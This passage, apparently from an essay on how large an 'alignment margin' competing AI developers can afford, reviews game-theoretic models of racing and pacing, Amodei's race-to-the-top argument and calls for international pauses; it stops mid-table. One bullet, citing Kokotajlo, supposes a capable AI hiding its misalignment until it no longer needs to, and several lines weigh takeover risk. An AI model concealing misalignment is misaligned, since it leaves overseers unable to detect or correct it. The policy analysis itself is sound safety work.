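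Such copying could make the leading system more likely to be aligned enough, as the invented figures from earlier illustrate. Suppose a careful developer takes a six-month margin, which gives its system an 89% chance of being aligned enough and leaves the developer a 60% chance of staying at the frontier. Its rival builds exactly to the best estimate, which gives the rival's system a 50% chance of being aligned enough. The chance that the leading system is aligned enough is then about 73%. If the rival copies two months of the margin, its system's chance rises to 70%. The careful developer then gives up four months relative to the rival, which in the earlier example left it an 80% chance of staying at the frontier. The chance that the leading system is aligned enough rises to about 85%.

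Amodei admits to "a real tension". A leading company can pull the others up more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If the careful developer's presence at the frontier makes everyone hurry, and both companies lose two months of alignment work as a result, their chances fall to 82% and 50%. The total drops back to about 76%, which erases most of the gain. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei's main evidence that the pull is stronger is his own experience of recruiting.

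Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor bargain. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead the race to the top, and its rivals join both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate", so even rivals that copied it perfectly would only arrive sooner at a standard that was too low. In terms of the formula, if every developer had the same level of alignment *m*, the chance that the leading system was aligned enough would be F(*m*) whichever developer led, and that chance could still be low if the standard they all copied was inadequate.

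Mowshowitz also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, the case for leading rests only on the extra influence that comes with being first, which has to outweigh the extra acceleration. This objection seems right, and it is harder to answer than the complaint about standards because it applies even to someone who thinks Anthropic's standards are good. Amodei's best answer would be that a company far behind would have no influence. That is a reason to stay close to the front, but it doesn't settle who should be first.

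The recruiting signal may also be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices decided their choice. The other company then gets a false impression of how much recruits care about safety. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival that overestimates the demand for safety isn't a serious problem for the race to the top, at least until it discovers its mistake.

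Safety practices can spread slowly between developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in April 2025 that Meta published a safety framework (a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond) 17 months after Anthropic did. That delay is longer than any lead in this industry. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler accepts that competition puts pressure on companies to be safer, particularly when customers are annoyed, but he thinks this falls short of ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. If the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, a single company that never copies a safety practice can be enough for a disaster.

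Even when rivals do adopt similar practices, the leader's example may not be the cause. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the companies' safety frameworks look alike. He also describes the government, as a customer, pressing for looser safeguards. Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contracting dispute and then a court case.

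The race to the top is also limited by what a rival can copy. Recruits and journalists know about practices, such as a published framework or a promise to admit outside evaluators. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators the day Amodei's September essay appeared. But outsiders can't see how far a system's alignment is from an unknown threshold, so a rival can adopt every visible habit of a careful company while aiming just above its best estimate of that threshold. Some practices do bear on this hidden margin. For example, an evaluator with an employee's access might notice that a safety team had no time to finish its tests. So the race to the top can improve alignment that customers never see, but only through practices that somebody can check, and it will probably spread the ones that are easiest to adopt first.

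The possible gain is large if effort makes much difference to the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He puts the existential risk from misalignment at 7% in a world with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. One company's example has so far produced much less political will and investment than that. Amodei no longer thinks the example is enough. He wrote in September that Anthropic had always wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and that he was now convinced the companies must also slow down.

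### Letting a rival go first

A developer might also hold back out of self-interest. If nobody knows whether a new kind of AI is safe, the first company to release it takes the risk, and its competitors learn from the result. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when this leads firms to wait and when they rush anyway.

The model has two identical firms and two periods. Each firm's system is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period when it is released, which costs the firm *L* in liability and costs society a larger sum, *D*. If a firm releases its system in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits tests its system privately. The test detects an unsafe system with probability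 β and never flags a safe one as unsafe. Firms that enter together share the market equally, but a firm that entered first with a safe system keeps more than half when the other enters.

Consider the case in which an immediate release loses money on average because the expected liability, λ*L*, is greater than the expected profit, 1 − λ. Suppose first that the tests are perfect. The firms then learn nothing from an early release they could not learn by testing, and they would both wait if they acted together. When they act separately, each firm compares two amounts.

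1. By releasing early on its own, a firm expects to lose λ*L* − (1 − λ) in the first period.
2. In the second period it gains from its head start, but only if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise it has no competitor to be ahead of or no product to sell. If the periods count equally, the expected gain is the probability that both are safe, multiplied by the first mover's share of the market minus one half.
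3. If the gain exceeds the loss, the firm releases early whatever its rival does.
4. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, the firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so, because two firms that enter together split the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.
5. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

If λ is 55% and *L* is 1, for example, the expected loss from releasing early is 0.10. The results depend on how large the head start is and whether the two systems tend to be unsafe together.

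| First mover's later share | Gain if the risks are independent | Gain if the risks are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020: both wait | 0.045: both wait |
| 70% | 0.041: both wait | 0.090: each rushes if it expects the other to |
| 80% | 0.061: each rushes if it expects the other to | 0.135: both rush |

Similar technology makes rushing more attractive here because the two systems are more likely to be safe together. Both are safe 45% of the time if their risks are identical, but only about 20% if the risks are independent. A firm with a safe system is therefore more likely to face a competitor later, so its head start is worth more. Choi and colleagues think AI firms' risks are correlated, since most systems descend from a few underlying models and methods.

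With imperfect tests, similarity can have the opposite effect. Suppose λ is still 55% and *L* is still 1, but the risks are identical, the test catches 87% of unsafe systems, and the first mover's later share falls to 55%. If both firms release at once, each expects to earn about 0.18, and if both wait, about 0.16. If only one releases, it expects 0.15, while the other expects 0.20 because it can watch what happens and enter only if the technology is safe. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both wait, although both would earn more by releasing.

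A rival's experience is useful to a firm only if their technologies are similar enough for that experience to outweigh the firm's own tests. Suppose the correlation between their risks is 0.5 and the rival's system has just failed. If the firm's system passes a test that catches half of unsafe systems, the firm will put the chance that its system is unsafe at 63% and stay out of the market. If the test catches 80% of them, the firm will put the chance at 41% and release the system despite the rival's failure.

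Choi and colleagues find that as λ rises, the danger changes from rushing to excessive delay, and that no firm releases early when λ is high enough. When the periods count equally (*L* = 1) and the firms can avoid a race driven by fear of missing out, a race requires a first mover's share of more than about 61% if λ is 55%, and more than 75% if λ is 60%. Above a λ of about 73%, even fear of missing out cannot start a race.

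Delay is "excessive" here if it lowers the two firms' profits. When the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early, so this delay is good for everyone except the firms' shareholders. The most encouraging part of the paper for an optimist about margins is that firms with no concern for the public can wait longer than is most profitable, purely because each would like the other to go first.

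There are reasons to doubt that Choi and colleagues' result carries over to a race between frontier developers. The firms in their model wait because they fear liability. By their calculation, a single firm's incentives match society's when its liability *L* equals *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm and *C* is what consumers gain from a safe system, relative to the firm's own gain. If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, it should be liable for a fifth of the harm. No company could pay for a fifth of the harm from losing control of AI. The first mover's advantage may also be large. Choi and colleagues mention several sources of it, including user data, the trouble of switching products, and the help that a better model gives in building the next one.

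Waiting may also be easier for a developer that is behind than for one trying to lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that compete over a risky technology. They find that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up. This makes the race safer, but the state that waits is not at the frontier.

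Choi and colleagues also leave out how much each firm invests in safety, so the only margin in their model is time. They treat the firms as identical, though they acknowledge that real companies differ and that Anthropic has a reputation for taking safety seriously. But they note that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher there, wrote when he resigned in February that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

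The assumption that matters most for an alignment margin is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one bad period. If it cannot, the information from an early release comes too late to help the firm that released it, and the firm that waited suffers the same catastrophe. Going second therefore protects a developer only against failures that everybody survives, such as a fault that leaks customers' data or an attack that engineers manage to stop. Those failures may contain warnings about worse ones. But a system that helps to build its successors does that work inside the company, often before any customer has used it, so a rival that waits to see what happens on release would miss what happened during that work.

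## The view that a large margin lasts only when rivals share it

A margin puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals do not keep one too. If every developer delays by the same eight months, none of them loses customers, recruits or a place at the frontier to another. In the earlier invented example, the leading system had a 67% chance of being aligned enough when only one developer kept an eight-month margin. If both developers kept it, the chance would be 93% whichever one led.

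On this view, how careful any one developer is matters less than whether they all slow down together. Many people inside the companies seem to agree. The economists Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, that urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In their own work, they study whether companies could share restraint without a government, and they are more hopeful about this than Gan, whose model of three competing labs appeared in November.

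### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The "safety threshold" is the highest capability that current safety work can handle. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

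There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or risk per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows. A pause does not end the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety work catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both firms develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β.

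The effective hazard expresses the danger of racing as a single number. It is the constant hazard at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing hazard. The firms' behavior depends on how this number compares with the cost of slowing from full speed to *g*, which has two possible values.

1. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(α − β).
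2. If one firm slows down alone, its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. The cost is (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Firms race, since each prefers racing even to a world where both pace |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other |
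| Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable and universal racing is not, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

The view that margins must be shared applies to the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which one firm starts at the threshold with a small lead. Its expected profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow if it races, and 0.3396 if it keeps to the threshold until its rival catches up and then races. Waiting gives the leader a short period of safety, but it loses its lead and then faces the same race.

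The same slowdown leaves the leader better off if the rival will also pace once it has caught up, and is then worth about 0.370 to the leader by the paper's formulas. Against a rival that always races, the leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing in this example. A leader that cared even a little about the harm to everyone else might accept that loss, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to support if firms count any of society's losses. But slowing would only briefly delay the danger, and no margin would last beyond that delay.

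Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, a hazard of 0.3 would then rule out universal racing, whereas before it was too low to sustain pacing. This is a reason to fund research that reduces the alignment tax even if rivals get the benefit. Such research may not be enough when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, because it also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain stable no matter how close safety comes to keeping up.

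Cooperation also has to start early. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms would have to pause for a long time, losing growth while still exposed to disaster. Beyond a certain distance they prefer to keep racing, even when the hazard is high enough that they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

### What rivals can see

Two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat works only if each firm can find out that the other has stopped, and a frontier company can keep a new model secret for months.

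Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes known to the rival only once the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then notices and starts racing but can't catch up, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

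The next table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the last column expresses each lag as how much a racing firm's profits could grow in that time if its rival did not advance.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can pace | Equivalent growth in profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 70% |
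| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |
| 1.0 or more | any | – |

If the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, firms have to know almost immediately what their rivals are building. They can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outsiders such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, could serve as "embedded evaluators" and track research inside the company. They could make a rival's restraint believable, which is different from judging whether its models are safe.

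In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first stays exposed while its unaware rival continues. If news travels fast, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. But each firm still prefers that the other stop first, so they develop further than they would if news were instant, by an expected amount of the same order as the average delay.

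Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop can be as damaging as slow detection. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or never. Faster detection can do harm in this range, because each firm has less to lose by waiting for confirmation and so is tempted to let the other stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping at once is stable again.

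### Why shared pacing may leave no margin

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not discuss alignment margins, and its cooperative outcome has none. In this model, a margin would be a gap between the firms' capability and a higher safety threshold. Below the threshold, the firms face no danger and faster development is more profitable, so they race until they reach it and then keep their capability exactly level with it.

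That is reasonable if everyone knows where the threshold is. But developers that agreed to pace themselves by a median estimate of it would have only a 50% chance of being on the safe side, like the rival with no margin in the earlier examples. Companies could therefore agree to restrain themselves and still have no margin.

Uncertainty might restore some of the margin. When nobody knows the threshold, the expected hazard starts to rise before capability reaches the best estimate, which gives firms a reason to stop short of it. A rough calculation with the same numbers shows how much. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 once capability passes the true threshold, and the threshold is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05. A capability gain of that size would raise a firm's own profits by about 10%. For simplicity, assume the firms learn nothing from surviving.

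Two firms that always move together do best by staying about 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate, where the chance of being on the safe side is about 92%. If each firm instead expects the other not to follow when it moves ahead, both move ahead until they are only about 0.75 standard deviations below, and the chance drops to about 77%. So rivalry can remove around half of a margin even when both firms hold back.

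If the uncertainty is four times as wide, the firms keep no margin at all. The danger then rises so gradually that the profit from the next step always outweighs the added risk, and they continue past the estimate. Wide uncertainty therefore can't be relied on to make profit-seeking firms cautious, since it leaves them no obvious place to stop. In laboratory games about climate tipping points, groups similarly tend to cooperate when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and to fail when it is large.

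*Racing to Ruin* allows for an unknown threshold more directly, since its disaster can be read as the moment development crosses that threshold. With instant news, rivals always go at least as far as a monopolist would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, if firms split the market equally regardless of what they do, they stop when the chance of having crossed the threshold is about 22%. If each firm's share depends on how far ahead it is, they stop somewhere between 44% and 78%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much of a margin competition could use up, even among firms that understand the danger and eventually stop.

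How much a firm has to lose also matters. Diekert's *Threatening thresholds?* models people who share a natural resource that collapses if they use more than an unknown amount. The less valuable the use they already know is safe, the more they experiment beyond it. If that safe use is worth little enough, the only equilibrium is to use up the resource at once. If the comparison holds for AI, a company that earns a lot from its current models has a good reason not to push further, while one that is losing money on them has much less reason to hold back.

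### Three labs and a common rule

Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also means the labs spend longer at each level of danger.

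A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them have at stake. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
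| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three labs together. At 0.06% of compute, it is close to a ban on capability research. Takeoff still ends within six years only because the compute stock doubles every six months. The option in the last row might be easier to accept politically. It would avoid much of the risk but leave an almost even chance of catastrophe.

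Gan explains the difference between racing and the common rule with a "hurdle", the reduction in hazard needed to persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. This hurdle is 33 times as high for a racing lab as for the labs acting together.

1. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the labs only the interest on their future earnings, at 0.25% a month. They accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by at least that much.
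2. A lab acting alone bears the whole cost of waiting but counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The other two thirds, the hazard externality, fall on its rivals. Its hurdle is therefore three times as high, at 0.75%.
3. Waiting also lowers the lab's odds of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5% a month. Since it still counts only a third of the hazard, this adds 7.5% to the hurdle.
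4. The total is about 8.3%.

How much of the race is due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If the labs stop competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each lab instead first has to count all of the hazard its own research creates, while still competing for the prize, the labs put 3.1% of their compute into capability research and the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that brings the remaining 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

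The shares differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Removing either force therefore closes most of the gap. Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In that run, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for the larger share.

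An ideal form of open source would remove both. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger of a frontier they all shared. Surprisingly, the labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. No such arrangement exists, since real labs publish late and keep some research private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

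A rule that sets safety effort but doesn't limit speed reduces the danger much less than one that does both. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits capability research. In the cases that Gan calculates, labs also speed up when more productive safety research lowers the danger, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain. He therefore expects no slowdown from September's White House Accord, whose voluntary controls and audits do not limit speed.

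### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan also holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share in response | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one lab's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint would achieve if every lab followed it. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the lab would also fall behind the frontier. If it cut its research to 10%, it would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about a fifth. At 0.06%, it would finish about four years after them, with a chance of around 1%.

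One lab that almost stops still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. That is a large benefit, so "achieves little" is true only by comparison with the common rule. Most of the reduction comes from the lab's own slowdown, because each of the three labs creates a third of the hazard and a lab that almost stops removes nearly all of its share. If its rivals did not respond, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61%. Their slowing down accounts for only the last four points.

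Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is large compared with what each lab has at stake apart from it. The prize must be more than three times as large with three labs, and more than eight times as large with four. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up. His main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so a small cut has no effect on rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since they expect rivals to match a convincing commitment to slow down.

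Alternatively, the hazard might depend only on the most capable system, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh. In that case, if one of two level firms slows and the other does not, the frontier moves as fast as before and the danger does not fall. A lab that believes this and has two close rivals has even less reason to hold back alone than Gan's table suggests.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland and Kokotajlo. These include the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the number of companies and the 40% chance that helps determine how productive safety research is. They are the group's judgements, not measurements.

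Gan also infers the strength of the competition rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and then choosing a value for a head start that would lead them to do so. The 8.3% hurdle therefore reflects how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed behaviour.

No level of competition can explain it when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month at a dangerous level adds more risk, and moving through quickly has a safety benefit of its own. If takeoff lasted nine months at full speed, a lab whose rivals put 50% of their compute into research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. Takeoffs this short are a real possibility, since Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period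 run from 9 to 18 months.

The main comparison still holds when the fit fails. If competition keeps its original strength and takeoff would last nine months, labs race at the maximum 95% and finish in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 63 months and the chance is about 10%. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous has less reason to trust the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the fit fails again, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs beyond 50%.

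### Whether firms can hold back without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that profit-seeking firms can pace themselves without a regulator if the danger is high enough and they can see each other's progress. In Gan's model, firms cannot pace themselves without a regulator. At the common rule's pace, one more month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.25%, but a lab deciding for itself would want a reduction of 8.3% in return for waiting that month. Each lab would therefore break a voluntary pledge to keep to that pace.

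The disagreement comes mostly from when labs can act. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so it can't reward a rival for restraint or punish one for abandoning it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can do both at any moment. Real developers can too, and Gan lists the lack of such responses among the limits of his work.

But Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, which agree about the hazard, while real developers are more numerous and disagree about it. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, a firm that put the effective hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival put it at 0.9 and was ready to pace. With more than two firms, any two that agreed to pace would also have to worry that a third would ignore the arrangement. Even in the model, racing is as stable as pacing in the middle range, so firms that are already racing need a reason to expect their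 rivals to change course at the same time. A public agreement might provide that reason without any penalties, if each company could check what the others were doing.

Whether a regulator is needed also depends on how large a margin people want. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves because a disaster would end their profits, and the common rule in Gan's model is the one that suits the labs best. Neither the pacing nor the rule accounts for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Even companies that trusted each other completely would therefore have reason to agree on a smaller margin than the public would choose, and someone outside the industry would have to require a larger one.

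## The view that no margin a racing developer can afford is large enough

Companies that slowed down together would still have to decide how much time was enough. People who hold the fourth view think it would take years, and that no developer can take that long while it is still racing. Their argument has five steps.

1. Before anyone can be highly confident that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) is aligned, people need years of work beyond what the fastest route to building one allows.
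2. The leading developer is only months ahead of its closest rival.
3. A developer that delays for longer than its lead stops being the leader, so its lead is the most it can spend.
4. Any margin it can afford is therefore too thin, however much its managers are willing to give up.
5. A country faces the same limit if its lead over other countries is shorter than the time needed. Only an agreement with those countries removes the limit.

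A developer may give up only part of its lead for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. Some 40% of the audience worked at frontier companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were about three months and a third of that lead. A show of hands is weak evidence of what companies will do. But if the audience was right, the margin is about one month, which in the invented table at the start would raise the chance of being aligned enough from 50% to about 60%.

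### An early estimate of the extra time

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an article on the explainer site Arbital, estimates how much time alignment adds. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally need "at least 50% longer serial time to complete", or two years longer, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that must follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it.

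If the reckless project takes time *t*, the careful one needs at least an extra *t*/2 or two years, whichever is less. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed. If a reckless project needed that long, a careful one would need at least another 12 to 18 months, which is four to six times a three-month lead. A large margin would take even longer, because that much extra time would give only a 25% chance of success, and a developer with no margin had a 50% chance in the earlier examples.

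Yudkowsky addresses readers who already accept that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal and that aligning one is not trivial. The main evidence he offers them comes from ordinary engineering. He thinks projects usually take at least 50% longer when they must be safe, must work the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, or must never fail catastrophically. One of his examples is NASA, which has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line.

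He also expects AI developers to face delays, because they would have to build monitoring tools, wait for people to approve major actions, and stop whenever something surprised them. They could not take only the precautions that turn out to matter, because "we don't know in advance which part of the system will nearly fail". This is an argument for a large margin as well as a claim about how much it would slow developers down.

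The estimate is rough because Yudkowsky chose the comparisons himself and the NASA figure is about money, not time. He also pictured programmers designing an AI piece by piece, whereas developers now align a model largely by training it further, and Leike found some of the remedies surprisingly simple. But people still need to check the work, and this becomes more of a constraint as AI speeds up everything else.

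### The AI Futures Project's case for years

In December, Lifland said the AI Futures Project believes nobody is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Because the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", he concludes that making the risk very small probably requires international coordination.

Kokotajlo gave reasons for expecting a long delay when Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presented an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

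- A capable AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to. Developers would then have no quick way to find the fault and fix it, as they can after a visible accident.
- Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. Four stops of three months each would already add a year.
- Some precautions may always cost time. If aligning a system takes more compute, for example, its training run may have to last longer.

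He also thinks three months is absurdly short for such a deep problem, and doubts that a decade would be enough if humans alone did the research.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposed alternative, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In this scenario, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and all AI research is public. The group wants governments to arrange the delay because it expects the winner of a race to have little lead and to be unwilling to slow down alone.

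Lifland currently recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while looking for ways to slow China down. The American margin would then be no longer than the American lead, which the group already considers too short. Lifland intends this fallback to be less dangerous than racing at full speed, but doesn't present it as safe.

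Even ten years might not make the risk very small. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions, and he cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. That is a large improvement, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same dangers. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the 2040 date in its story is not a deadline.

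People who think the danger is high disagree about how much a few months would help. Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. According to the introduction to his November lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he does not think any available fix can be counted on yet, and he believes developers should probably slow down now. His view leaves open that a modest margin could help. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the bleaker view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works: with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

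The two positions imply different relationships between the margin and F, the chance that a system is aligned enough. If the more pessimistic one is right, F stays close to zero at every margin a racing developer could keep, so it hardly matters whether the developer takes one month or ten. If F instead rises steadily from the first month, a margin can be well worth having even when it is far too small for high confidence.

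### Amodei's reply

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI would also be one of the best defences against AI that somebody else built carelessly. He writes that the risks will never be exactly zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

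He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because its benefits will be great, and because he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want to go more slowly, and proposes laws that would require audits, let the government block dangerous models, and limit how soon companies may use a new model to improve later ones.

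Lifland takes Amodei to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. He infers this from how little the essay relies on international coordination, and acknowledges that Amodei never says it outright. Amodei's plan includes working with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The two men agree on audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, though Lifland's group wants to gain years and expects the waiting period to gain only months.

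They may disagree partly about what "very small" means. In the invented table from the start, ten months of delay left a 5% chance of failure. If every two months after that removed a third of the remaining risk, it would take 18 months in total to reach 1% and 30 months to reach 0.1%. So somebody could share Amodei's optimism about alignment and still need years of delay to meet a stricter standard.

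Amodei's doubts about feasibility are easier to support. Semafor's *View* compares the plan for a US–China agreement to a fairy tale, and the AI Futures Project, which proposed the plan, puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. A long pause could also end badly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan would halt software progress from about 2030 while the world's compute kept growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo's answer is that if the agreement breaks down, the parties should destroy the data centres built since it was made. They would have to cooperate on this just after their cooperation had failed, or destroy each other's data centres.

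These are strong objections to the remedy, but they don't address the first step of the argument. If alignment takes years and no government will agree to wait, the work will still take years and the risk will be high.

### Whether AI labour can turn years into months

The most direct challenge to the first step is that AI systems could do most of the alignment research, so a developer could fit years of work into months. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a backup plan along these lines for a world without a global pause. The careful companies at the front would pause together at the last possible moment, when AIs on the brink of superintelligence could help with the research. The pause would last as long as their joint lead over the first careless company. If those AIs made the work ten times faster, a three-month lead would allow 30 months of research at today's pace. Alexander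 calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped.

How far this goes depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose the work would take people ten years, and AI does a share *f* of it 100 times faster while people do the rest at their usual speed. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the total time as 10 × (1 − *f* + *f*/100) years.

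| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed |
|---|---|
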